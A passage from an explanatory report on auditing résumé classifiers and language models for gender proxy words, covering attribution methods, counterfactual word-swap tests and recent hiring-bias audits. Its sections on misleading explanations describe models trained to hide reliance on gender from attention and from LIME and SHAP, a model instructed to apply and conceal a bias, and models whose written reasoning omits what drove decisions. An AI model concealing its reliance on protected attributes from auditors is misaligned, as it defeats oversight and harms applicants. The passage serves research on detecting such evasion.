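3. Examine the words that rank high on both lists, and decide whether each is relevant to the job.

For a linear hiring model, an auditor can combine the two lists by multiplying each word's weight by the difference between the shares of women and men who use it. For "women's" this is −0.56 × (0.20 − 0.005), or about −0.11. The products for all the words add up to the gap between women's and men's average log-odds. Tschantz warns that some training methods use any feature with even a slight association with the outcome, so almost every word may be a proxy to some degree. An auditor may therefore need to start with the largest effects.

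In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) carried out the gender half of this procedure. They took 8,992 letters for applicants to a US anaesthesiology residency, replaced the names with placeholders and changed all male terms to female ones. They then trained three language models to predict each applicant's gender. The models associated words such as "humanitarian", "delightful" and "children" with women, and "military", "combat" and "humble" with men.

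The list is based on a weak signal. The best model was right 63% of the time, but 69% of the letters were for men, so guessing "man" every time would have scored higher. Its accuracy averaged 57% across letters for men and letters for women, compared with 50% for random guessing. Alexander and colleagues also had no data on who got a place, so they couldn't test whether any of these words affected an applicant's chances.

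### Coefficients and SHAP values

In logistic regression, a word's simplest attribution is its coefficient, or weight. An engineer can sort the vocabulary by weight and read the most negative entries. Neural models require other methods.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which explains one prediction at a time and works for any model. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players. Here the players are the features and the profit is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. The calculation has three steps:

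1. Start from the average score, as if nothing were known about the résumé.
2. Reveal its features one at a time in some order. After each one, calculate the expected score given everything revealed so far, and credit the change to that feature.
3. Repeat this for every possible order and average each feature's credits.

The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions that add up this way and meet two other conditions: a missing feature's attribution is zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

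For a linear model with independent features, the calculation reduces to a short formula. The SHAP value of word j is

wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

Revealing a word replaces its average contribution with its actual one. The change is the same whichever other words have already been revealed, so the order doesn't matter. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives a full proof.

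In the worked example, the weight of "women's" is −0.56 and its mean is 0.044, because 440 of the 10,000 résumés contain it. A résumé with the word gets an attribution of −0.56 × (1 − 0.044), or about −0.53. A résumé without it gets about +0.02, which slightly raises its score for not mentioning a women's club.

For other models, the exact calculation requires a score for every subset of the features, and even 30 words have over a billion subsets. Software therefore estimates SHAP values from a sample of subsets.

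### Credit for a feature the model never saw

Words on real résumés are correlated, so "expected score" can be defined in more than one way. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two versions of SHAP. The interventional version fills in the unknown words without regard to the known ones, so a word that the model ignores gets zero credit and the short formula still holds. The observational version uses the correlations in the data, so knowing one word changes the expectation for the others. It splits credit among correlated words, and even a word that the model ignores can get some.

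Chen and colleagues showed this with health data on 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received credit under the observational version because it correlates with the inputs.

This property can expose a proxy. In the worked example, the observational version can give gender an attribution even though gender was never an input to the classifier. A woman with "women's" on her résumé gets −0.49 for the word and −0.04 for being a woman. A woman without the word also gets −0.04 for her gender. But these numbers could mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change, because the classifier responds only to the word.

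Interventional values are therefore better for the hiring model, since a word that the model ignores can't lower anyone's score. Observational values are better for the list of gendered words, which should include every word that correlates with gender, even those that a lasso dropped as duplicates. Chen and colleagues tested a similar problem with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated response to a drug. When they explained a lasso model, observational values ranked more of the 40 near the top than interventional values did. Training with elastic net instead of lasso also spread the credit among correlated genes.

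Another approach uses attributions to combine the lists automatically. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes the Equal Treatment Inspector, which trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the first model's attributions instead of from the text. If the second model does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. Words that don't influence the first model can't help the second, because their attributions are always zero.

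The test measures success by AUC, the probability that the second model ranks a randomly chosen woman above a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 is chance. In the worked example, the attribution for "women's" gives an AUC of 0.60. The AUC would still be 0.60 if the word's weight were −0.01, because the attributions would separate the same people. The AUC can therefore detect unequal treatment but does not measure whether it is large enough to matter.

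The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a related measure that does depend on size. It is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' attributions, which is how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other. In the worked example, the simplest form of this distance is 0.11, the same size as the weight multiplied by the difference in usage.

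### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when one input number changes slightly. It serves as a coefficient for a neural network, but it can mislead where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output.

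Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, which for text can be word vectors filled with zeros. The program moves from the baseline to the actual text in small steps along a straight line and calculates the gradients at each step. It then multiplies each input number's average gradient by that number's total change. The results add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline, and 20 to 300 gradient calculations are usually enough.

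In the worked example, integrated gradients gives "women's" a score of −0.56, because the log-odds change by −0.56 per unit all along the line from the baseline to the résumé. SHAP gives −0.53 because it compares the résumé with the average one, not with an empty one. The methods can also disagree more sharply. One example is a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

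Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, used integrated gradients to look for proxy words in a résumé scorer trained on the gender-biased scores in FairCVdb, a set of artificial applicant profiles. With the language model BERT processing the biographies, women made up 31% of the scorer's top 500, compared with 51% when the scorer was trained on the fair scores.

For each profile, the researchers took the 20 tokens with the highest attributions, then listed the ones that came up most often for women and for men in each job sector. The women's lists included "husband" and "children" for education and "family" for healthcare. The men's list for education included "technology", "engineering" and "economics". The researchers then masked the tokens on the lists, along with all names, and retrained the scorer on the same biased scores. Women's share of the top 500 rose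 to 49%.

So the attributions and the names together covered most of what the scorer had used to infer gender. But the lists also included openly gendered words, which identify a person's gender far more reliably than "children" or "family", so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from finding the less obvious words.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, requires only the ability to submit texts to a model and read the scores. To explain Maria Keller's score, LIME would make thousands of copies of her résumé, delete random words from each, and have the classifier score them all. It would then fit a small linear model that predicts the score from the words left in each copy, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original, and present that model's weights as the explanation.

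Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied partly on the word "Posting", which came from the posts' headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because the test posts had the same headers.

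LIME limits the number of words in each explanation, so a proxy that ranks eleventh won't appear in a list of ten. Its small linear model may also fit badly if the effect of "women's" depends heavily on the words around it.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents a method for cases where a vendor won't let an auditor submit thousands of altered résumés, and applies it to résumé decisions by a commercial language model. The researchers added each applicant's race, gender and political orientation to the text to be explained, although the language model had seen only a résumé summary. If gender ranked high in such an explanation, that would show that decisions differed by gender, but not that the language model had inferred anyone's gender.

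### Words that slip through

An auditor who ranks words by attribution can miss correlated words that share a penalty, just as in a list of weights. Retraining without a suspect word doesn't solve this. *Feature Importance* (2023) points out that removing a feature that is perfectly correlated with another may not reduce the model's accuracy, so the feature seems unimportant. Since SHAP values add up, an auditor can total them for a group of related words, but first has to know which words belong together.

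Splitting words into tokens causes a similar problem. A model may split "Larkmoor" into "Lark" and "moor", and each piece then gets its own attribution. A list of tokens would combine this "moor" with the one in "Dartmoor". Alexander and colleagues found that SHAP sometimes highlighted word fragments. The software is designed to rejoin them, but the result doesn't always match how the model processed the text.

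Rare names are the easiest to miss. To summarise a whole model, analysts often average the absolute SHAP value of each word over all résumés. Suppose that "Larkmoor" appears on ten of the 10,000 résumés and has a weight of −0.54, close to that of "women's":

| Word | Résumés with the word | SHAP value when present | Average absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| women's | 440 | −0.53 | 0.047 |
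| Larkmoor | 10 | −0.54 | 0.001 |

The model penalises a Larkmoor graduate as much as the captain of the women's chess club, but the college's name seems over 40 times less important than "women's". Alexander and colleagues considered only tokens that appeared at least 20 times, which is a sensible way to reduce noise but would have excluded Larkmoor. Averaging only over the résumés that contain a word would reveal the penalty, along with many accidental ones. An auditor who already has a list of women's colleges can avoid both problems by treating the colleges as one feature.

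### Attention and other misleading explanations

Many neural models calculate attention weights, which determine how much each token's vector contributes to a weighted average. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to display as highlighting on a text, but they don't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. They also apply to vectors that may already contain information from neighbouring words.

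Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that attention weights can be an unreliable guide to which words a model uses. They trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which most surgeons were men and most other physicians were women. The models were more accurate with gender words than without them, so they were using those words. The researchers then retrained the models with a penalty for attention to gender words. That attention fell almost to zero, while accuracy hardly changed.

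Three graduate students looked at the highlighted biographies. They thought gender had influenced about two thirds of the predictions when they saw the original attention weights, but none when they saw the manipulated ones. In a related task, the researchers set the attention on pronouns to zero after training. One model could still identify gender almost perfectly because its vectors for nearby words also contained that information.

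LIME and SHAP can also be fooled. Both test a model on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that used only race or gender to judge real records but switched to a harmless feature when they detected an altered one. On three datasets about crime and credit, LIME ranked the harmless feature as the most important in nearly every case. SHAP was harder to fool, but it also missed the bias in most cases. These experiments used tables of data rather than text, but a résumé with random words missing is probably also easy to recognise as altered.

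*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests defences against the same kind of attack. The researchers used such attacks to create models that relied only on a protected feature while SHAP or LIME attributed their predictions to other features. They then tested three measures of an explanation's quality that don't require knowing the correct explanation. One of them, AXE, always scored the correct explanation better than the false ones. This would help an auditor choose between conflicting explanations, as long as one of them is correct.

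### Tests on unfair text classifiers

Most developers are not trying to deceive anyone, so it also matters how well attribution works on ordinary models. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this on models that detect hate speech. They used five language models, 16 variants of attribution methods and two collections of online comments that mentioned race, gender or religion. In each comment, they replaced the word for one group with the word for another, such as "female" with "male", and recorded how much the model's prediction changed. They then checked whether the comments with the largest changes were also those where the group word had the largest attribution.

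The most effective methods included occlusion, which removes a token and measures the change in the output, and some that used the size of a token's gradient, ignoring its direction. On 4,000 comments about race, the researchers used one of these gradient methods to flag the half of the predictions with the highest attributions. Swapping the group word changed the flagged predictions by an average of 5.02 percentage points and the others by 0.09. Flagging by attribution also identified biased predictions better than asking a language model which ones were biased.

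Attribution was much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. The researchers ranked the models by their average attribution to group words, then compared that ranking with the models' measured unfairness on new comments. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the words in a few hundred comments and measuring the changes directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased can alter its attributions, which makes comparisons between models unreliable.

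Attention was especially vulnerable to this. When the researchers reduced bias by training a model to pay less attention to group words, attention became much worse at revealing the remaining bias. An engineer trying to reduce bias can therefore accidentally produce a milder version of what Pruthi and colleagues did on purpose. Occlusion and most methods based on gradient size still worked on the retrained models.

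These results come from a different task, and the researchers supplied the list of group words in advance. The methods only had to measure a model's reliance on words like "female", not find proxies for gender such as "Larkmoor" or "helped".

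## Finding proxy words by counterfactual tests

Feature attribution can suggest which words a résumé classifier penalises, and a counterfactual test can then check a suspect word directly. Like LIME, the test only requires the auditor to submit texts and read the results, so it works even on a commercial model whose inner workings are secret.

### One change, many résumés

The auditor makes two versions of a résumé that differ only in the chosen cue, has the model score both, and records the difference in scores. The auditor repeats this with many résumés, then tests whether the differences lean in one direction more than expected by chance.

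For Maria Keller's résumé, the two versions might read "captain of the women's chess club" and "captain of the chess club". In the invented linear classifier, removing "women's" raises the score by 0.8 in log-odds. The change would be the same on any other résumé, so one pair is enough. A neural model needs many pairs, because the word's effect can depend on the surrounding words.

Even in a linear model, deleting the same word can change the decision for one applicant and not another. Deleting "women's" takes Maria Keller from 38% to 57%, past the firm's cut-off, but a stronger applicant might go from 88% to 94% and get an interview either way. An auditor who tested only excellent résumés could conclude that the word makes no difference.

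### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the idea into a formal requirement. Let f(x) be the model's score for a text x, and let Φ(x) be the set of altered versions of x. A model is counterfactually fair, within a tolerance ε, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

Garg and colleagues call the property counterfactual token fairness when the altered versions come from swapping words on a fixed list. If f is the probability of an interview and ε is 0.05, the firm's classifier fails on Maria Keller's résumé, because f differs by about 0.2 between the versions.

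The paper's own models detected toxic comments. An ordinary one gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The gap for a whole dataset is the average absolute difference in score between each text and its altered versions. It was 0.140 for 35 identity words in short, non-toxic forum comments.

A single bad pair violates the requirement, but the average can look small when only a few words produce large gaps. The absolute value also hides whether the score rose or fell. An average gap of 0.05 could mean that "women's" always lowers an applicant's score by 0.05, or that any edit raises or lowers it by that amount at random. An auditor looking for a penalty should therefore keep the sign of each gap.

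A model that passes the test may also do no better than an ordinary model on words outside the list. Garg and colleagues trained another version of their model with a single placeholder in place of all 35 listed words, which necessarily made its gap for those words zero. For words outside the list, its gap was 0.090, almost the same as the ordinary model's 0.091. A résumé classifier could likewise pass a test on "women's" and still penalise "sorority".

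Testing one word at a time can also miss a penalty when a text contains several gender cues. Deleting only "women's" from Maria Keller's résumé leaves "Larkmoor College" in place. If a neural model treats either cue as sufficient evidence of gender, deleting just one won't change the score, so each looks harmless when tested alone. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) addresses this problem by changing more than one sensitive word at a time, which would reveal the penalty here.

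### McNemar's test for yes/no decisions

Many screening tools return a decision instead of a score. Suppose an auditor adds a line about captaining a chess club to 1,000 résumés, then makes a second version of each in which it is a women's chess club. The tool decides as follows:

| | "women's chess club": interview | "women's chess club": reject |
|---|---|---|
| "chess club": interview | 380 | 42 |
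| "chess club": reject | 18 | 560 |

The tool treated both versions alike in 940 pairs, which provide no evidence about the direction of an effect. McNemar's test uses only the other 60, called discordant pairs. If "women's" made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, and they would split roughly 30 to 30. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

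(42 − 18)² / (42 + 18) = 9.6

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 500 tests (p = 0.002).

Pairing makes the test sensitive because comparing each résumé with itself removes the differences between applicants, which are much larger than the effect of one word. The interview rates are 42.2% without "women's" and 39.8% with it. If these rates came from two unrelated groups of 1,000 applicants, chance would produce a difference of at least 2.4 points more than a quarter of the time. Some language models give different answers to the same text on different runs. This adds discordant pairs in both directions, which makes a real effect harder to detect but doesn't create a false one.

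If the tool returns scores, the auditor can use a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error.

Testing many words leads to false alarms. If an auditor tests 90 harmless words at the usual 5% threshold, four or five can be expected to look harmful by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each word would need a p-value below 0.00056, and the result above would no longer be significant. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models in hiring, uses the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results.

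### Different words or a different person

A word swap shows how the model would have scored Maria Keller if she had described her life in other words, not how it would have scored her if she had been a man. A man could not have gone to Larkmoor, and his jobs, hobbies and writing style might have differed too. Garg and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that they change only the words in a text, not anyone's identity. They also note social scientists' objection that it may make no sense to change a person's race while holding everything connected with it fixed. A similar objection could be made about gender.

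A classifier can pass every test that swaps gendered words and still give a woman a lower score than she would have received had she been a man. For example, a classifier that scores only Java experience passes all of these tests. But if girls in Maria Keller's town had fewer chances than boys to learn programming, she might have had more Java experience, and so a higher score, had she been a man.

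In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) created pairs of texts for the second question. They used a causal model in which an applicant's gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect how well qualified the applicant is. For each counterfactual, they kept the random factors behind one applicant fixed, changed the gender, and recalculated everything that depends on it. The language model GPT-4o then wrote a new personal statement from the same template and background story. A classifier that ignored every sign of gender could still score the two statements differently, because the applicant's education may have changed.

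They used these pairs to judge methods of explaining a model's predictions. One method asks a language model to edit the text to change something such as the person's gender. It had done well on short restaurant reviews, where the correct answers also came from people editing texts. On the personal statements, it ranked two effects correctly only 52% of the time. The best method, which looks for a similar existing text with the other gender, reached 72%. A plausible edit is therefore a poor guide to how the statement would read if the person's life had gone differently.

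The drawback is that someone has to specify how gender affects a person's life. Toker and colleagues don't claim that their causal model matches the real world, and no auditor knows what degree Maria Keller would have taken as a man. This matters little in a search for proxy words, because the auditor is testing the word itself.

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) studied the second question without editing individual résumés. They generated 60,884 résumés in which education, experience, names and home states followed US population statistics. They split the effect of gender or race on a model's score into a part that ran through education and experience, a part that ran through names and addresses, and a direct part. In 6 of 120 cases, the direct part and the other two cancelled out, so the total effect was close to zero.

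Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé had no photo and didn't state the applicant's gender or race. They think the models inferred the attribute from names or education. Their statistical method also merged some detailed categories into broader ones. If it merged first names, part of the "direct" effect could come from information in the exact name that the broader category lost.

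### What to compare "women's chess club" with

The result of a word swap depends on the replacement. With the weights from Maria Keller's example, where "captain" adds 0.2 and "women's" subtracts 0.8, four comparisons give these results:

| "Captain of the women's chess club" against | Difference in log-odds | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| "captain of the chess club" | −0.8 | Adding the word "women's" |
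| "captain of the city chess club" | −0.8 | "Women's" against a neutral word, at equal length |
| "captain of the men's chess club" | −0.8 | A women's club against a men's club |
| no entry | −0.6 | The whole entry, including the credit for being captain |

The natural first test is to compare "women's chess club" with "chess club", which shows what the applicant loses by including "women's". Removing the word also makes the text one word shorter and the club less specific. Comparing with "city chess club" controls for both.

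"Men's chess club" is as long as "women's chess club" and also describes a single-sex club, so comparing them shows whether the model treats the two genders differently. But the phrase is rare, since clubs full of men usually call themselves chess clubs, and a model may react to the unusual wording. The comparison can also make a harmful model look fair. If "men's" and "women's" both had a weight of −0.8, the difference would be zero, but women would lose more because they are the ones with such a word on their résumés.

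Leaving the entry out helps the applicant decide whether to mention the club, but it is a poor test for a proxy word. If the weight of "captain" were +0.9, the entry would raise her score by 0.1, even though "women's" would still lower it by 0.8.

Parallel entries for women and men are hard to write. In the software engineer examples from *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), the White woman is "President, Society of European Women in Computer Science" and the White man is "Chair, European Computer Science Society". Only the woman's entry names a gender, and the offices also differ. Assigning the offices at random would even them out over many résumés, but the difference in naming a gender would remain.

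Some tests change several cues at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), the female and male versions of a résumé differ in name, title, pronouns, an adjective in the opening line, a phrase about leadership and a sentence about colleagues. Changing these cues together is more likely to produce a measurable effect, and some of them resemble the way gender shows up on real résumés. The auditor then has to change the cues one by one to find out which ones the model uses.

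College names are the hardest case because they also carry information unrelated to gender. An auditor who compares Larkmoor with a famous technical university will measure the classifier's reaction to prestige and subject strength along with any reaction to a women's college. The auditor should instead compare it with a mixed college in the same region that is about as selective and has a similar computer science department. No two colleges match exactly, so the auditor should use several of each kind and check whether the difference persists.

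*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this problem in a test for racial bias. The researchers added membership of a college alumni network to résumés without names, using Howard or Morehouse to signal a Black applicant and Georgetown or Emory to signal a White one. They acknowledge that these names also signal prestige, region and academic focus. Morehouse is also a men's college, so the comparison mixes in gender. The researchers then used a separate dataset to find directions associated with race in the models' internal vectors. Removing these directions shrank the differences in results between the colleges, which is their best evidence that race mattered.

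### When the two texts should score differently

Some swaps should change a model's score. Garg and colleagues note that "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so a good toxicity model should score them differently. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and leave them out of Φ(x). One of their models was trained to give nearly equal scores to all swaps, including asymmetric ones. It misclassified 83 toxic comments containing identity words that the ordinary model had classified correctly. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these comments had an asymmetric counterfactual.

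On résumés, the exceptions depend on the job. Captaining a women's chess club prepares someone for programming just as well as captaining any other chess club, so the two versions of Maria Keller's résumé should get the same score. For a job coaching a women's rowing team, experience with a women's team would be relevant, so a higher score for it could be fair. If Larkmoor taught no computer science, a lower score for its graduates could also be fair, though the degree subject on a résumé would be better evidence than the college's name.

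A statistical test can't decide which reasons for a difference in scores are legitimate. Yu and colleagues counted education and experience as legitimate and names and addresses as illegitimate, but say other classifications are possible. Auditors should decide which pairs deserve equal scores before they see the results, or they may be tempted to justify whatever gap appears.

### An automated search for hidden biases

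All these tests require someone to think of the word first. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this step. They looked for factors that change a language model's decision but that the model doesn't cite when it writes out its reasoning. They tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. For hiring, each model read a résumé and a description of a software engineering job and decided whether to interview the applicant. There were 1,336 résumés, and the search had six steps:

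1. A program sorts the résumés into ten groups of similar texts. A language model reads three from each group and lists attributes that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see the tested model's decisions.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of a résumé, one with more of the attribute and one with less.
3. Another language model rates up to 100 of these pairs on a five-point scale for how cleanly they isolate the attribute. The attribute stays in the search if at least 75% of the pairs get a 4 or 5.
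4. The program drops any attribute that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original résumés.
5. The tested model decides on both versions, starting with 200 résumés and doubling the number at each stage. The program applies McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. It stops early if the evidence is very strong or if the attribute has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance.
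6. At each stage, the program checks the reasoning in the discordant pairs and drops the attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of them.

The third step removed most of the candidates. The language model proposed 260 attributes for the hiring task. Three were duplicates and 167 failed the quality check, which left 90. In the test for elite colleges, for example, the less prestigious version often had a two-year degree instead of a bachelor's, and only 55% of the pairs passed. In one test for résumé length, only 10% passed, because longer versions also listed more achievements. All the pairs passed in the test that added pronouns beside the applicant's name.

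The search then reported these effects on the interview rate, in percentage points:

| Model | Advantage for women | Advantage for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | none reported | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | none reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | none reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none reported | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
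| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

The ranges arise because the search tested several versions of the same idea, such as changing the pronouns or the first name. QwQ-32B also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, by 4.0 points, although the job description didn't list language skills.

A model marked "None reported" may still be biased, because the search discards any attribute the model openly cites. For each model, the sixth step removed between 36 and 55 of the 90 attributes, some with far larger effects than any in the table. Living near the job was worth 20 points for one model, and a stated willingness to learn was worth 18. This filter suits the researchers' aim of finding what a model's written reasoning leaves out. Someone searching for proxy words should keep the discarded attributes, since an applicant loses the interview whether or not the model mentions the reason.

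The gender results also come from explicit indicators rather than proxy words. The versions differed in names, pronouns or labels such as "male Director", so the results show that the models responded to gender, but not that they responded to a women's club or college. Spanish is closer to a proxy. To test whether other languages had the same effect, the researchers compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin on four models, using 200 résumés. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and +2.0 points. This suggests that ethnic associations play a part, but none of the effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and QwQ-32B was not among the four models.

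About a third of the effects in the three tasks passed a strict significance test but have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two sets of decisions as unrelated groups and so loses the advantage of pairing, as in the chess club example.

The exact wording of the pairs also matters. When the researchers had the pairs rewritten twice for Gemma 3 12B, one version of the gender effect was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points across the three wordings. Testing only one job is a more serious limit, because in the Bocconi experiment the direction of the gender gap depended on the occupation.

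To check the whole method, the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias in loan decisions and hide it. The search found 34 of 40 such biases. It can only find biases that the first language model proposes, though an engineer could add candidates by hand, including the words from an attribution list.

### A gap that depended on the question

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) show how the form of a test can affect its result. They wrote 20 résumés for four professional occupations in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. One version had no sign of the applicant's background. The other 30 suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through explicit, moderate or faint cues, with two wordings for each combination of background and cue strength. The versions differed only in the "Additional Information" section at the end, in details such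 as community work and interests. Every résumé listed English as the only language, because Tan and colleagues had traced most of the leak in their experiment to languages.

Chen and Xiao first asked nine openly available language models to name each applicant's background or answer that they couldn't tell. The models named the intended group 75.7% of the time. All nine were right every time with explicit cues, so a test with only those cues would have shown no difference between them. With faint cues, their success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many explicit cues the test included.

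Next, the models compared résumés in pairs and picked the better applicant. When Chen and Xiao forbade ties, applicants from one group won only 0.39 times as often as Anglo applicants. This looks severe, since a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment practice. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap disappeared.

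Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious and attribute it to the test's design. When forced to choose, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. They also tended to pick a résumé with an "Additional Information" section over the same résumé without one, whatever the section contained. They picked the résumé with the section about 65% of the time when the section had no ethnic cues, and 59% to 63% of the time when it did.

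The models' preference for the first résumé can't explain the whole gap if they saw each pair in both orders. A model that always picks the first résumé would then give each version half the wins, for a ratio of 1. The forced choice may instead have magnified a very weak preference. If a model rates two résumés at 80.00 and 79.99 and has to pick one, the lower-rated one never wins, and the ratio is zero.

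The models' separate scores fit this reading. When they rated each résumé from 0 to 100, any consistent difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points. Most models also shortlisted every applicant, as expected, since each résumé met all the mandatory criteria for the job. A penalty is unlikely to change the decision on such résumés, as with the strong applicant whose probability fell from 94% to 88%.

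Whether a tiny preference matters depends on how an employer uses the model. If the tool compares each score with a fixed cut-off, a tenth of a point would rarely cause a rejection. But a tool that passes on only the ten best of 500 applicants must often choose between people with nearly equal scores, so a small but consistent preference could exclude many of them. The test should therefore use the same kind of decision as the real tool, and the auditor should report results with and without ties.

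### Controls for order, length and small edits

When a model compares two résumés, the auditor should submit each pair in both orders and average the results. Otherwise a model that favours the first résumé will seem to favour whichever group the auditor listed first.

The test needs to control for length because models may score longer text higher. *Before a Human Reads the Name* kept the average difference in length between versions to at most 1.3 words. When testing a single entry, the simplest solution is to replace it with something similar, such as a line about another club, instead of deleting it.

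A third control measures how much the score moves after an edit that shouldn't matter. Seshadri and colleagues tested four models this way, each of which ranks résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. They took the five highest-ranked résumés for each job and changed the applicant's first name to one that suggested another gender or race. On average, about 46% of the changed résumés dropped out of the top five.

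The controls weaken this as evidence of bias. Swapping names within a group, such as one White woman's name for another, had a similar effect. Typing errors and replacing line breaks with spaces also pushed résumés out. For one model, the spacing change alone removed 73% of the top five. Résumés often rank near the top partly because of small accidents of wording, so almost any edit can push some of them out.

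Adding "city" or "evening" to "chess club" is a suitable neutral edit to compare with adding "women's". If these words lower the score as often and as much as "women's" does, the model is unstable, but the test does not show a penalty specific to women.

Comparing name changes in both directions helps to separate bias from instability, because random changes should affect women and men about equally. In the model that was very sensitive to spacing, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed 63% of the résumés out of the top five, while the opposite change pushed out 28%, a difference too large for general instability to explain. The other three models were more sensitive to the change from a woman's name to a man's.

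## What language models do with gendered cues on résumés

Amazon's models learned from résumés submitted to the company. An employer who asks a general-purpose language model to rate applicants doesn't train it on past résumés, so the model can't learn a penalty for "women's" from hiring labels. It can still respond to gendered cues, and recent audits have found some cues that help women and others that hurt them.

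### How a preference arises without hiring labels

Suppose the firm gives a language model its job advertisement and Maria Keller's résumé, and asks whether to interview her, yes or no. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but only "yes" and "no" matter here. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities corresponds to the log-odds in the linear classifier. If "yes" gets 55% and "no" gets 45%, the log-odds are 0.20. If adding "women's" before "chess club" changes this to 52% and 48%, the log-odds fall by 0.12 to 0.08, although the answer is still "yes".

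Such a shift can come from pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Webster (2025) notes in *Fairness Is Not Enough* that this text contains stereotypes and traces of past inequality, and that even a name can call up associations with gender, race and class. ConceptNet's sentiment classifier learned to give "Shaniqua" a low score in a similar way, through word vectors.

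After pretraining, developers train the model to give the kinds of answers people prefer when comparing pairs, and to avoid discriminatory ones. This can weaken an association learned in pretraining, but it can also overcorrect and turn a penalty for women into a bonus. Several models scored women higher than men in a large experiment, and Webster reports that An and colleagues attributed this to overcorrection.

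In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 13 models on pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except that one had a man's name and the other a woman's. Each model answered yes or no for 48,048 pairs, based on real US job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. Ten of the twelve models from 2024 or later favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear difference.

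Gao and colleagues suggest that later training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as the methods improved, brought them closer to it. Their data are consistent with this but include only one model from 2023, and successive models also differ in size and pretraining text. A direct test would give the same résumés to one model before and after its later training.

The prompt also matters because it sets the model's role and what it should judge. In the salary experiment in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, researchers sometimes told the models to base their estimate "on the name only", although the models still received the whole résumé. This instruction widened the gap between estimates for men and women in eight of ten combinations of model and role. For Mistral in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the gap rose from 2.1% to 4.3%.

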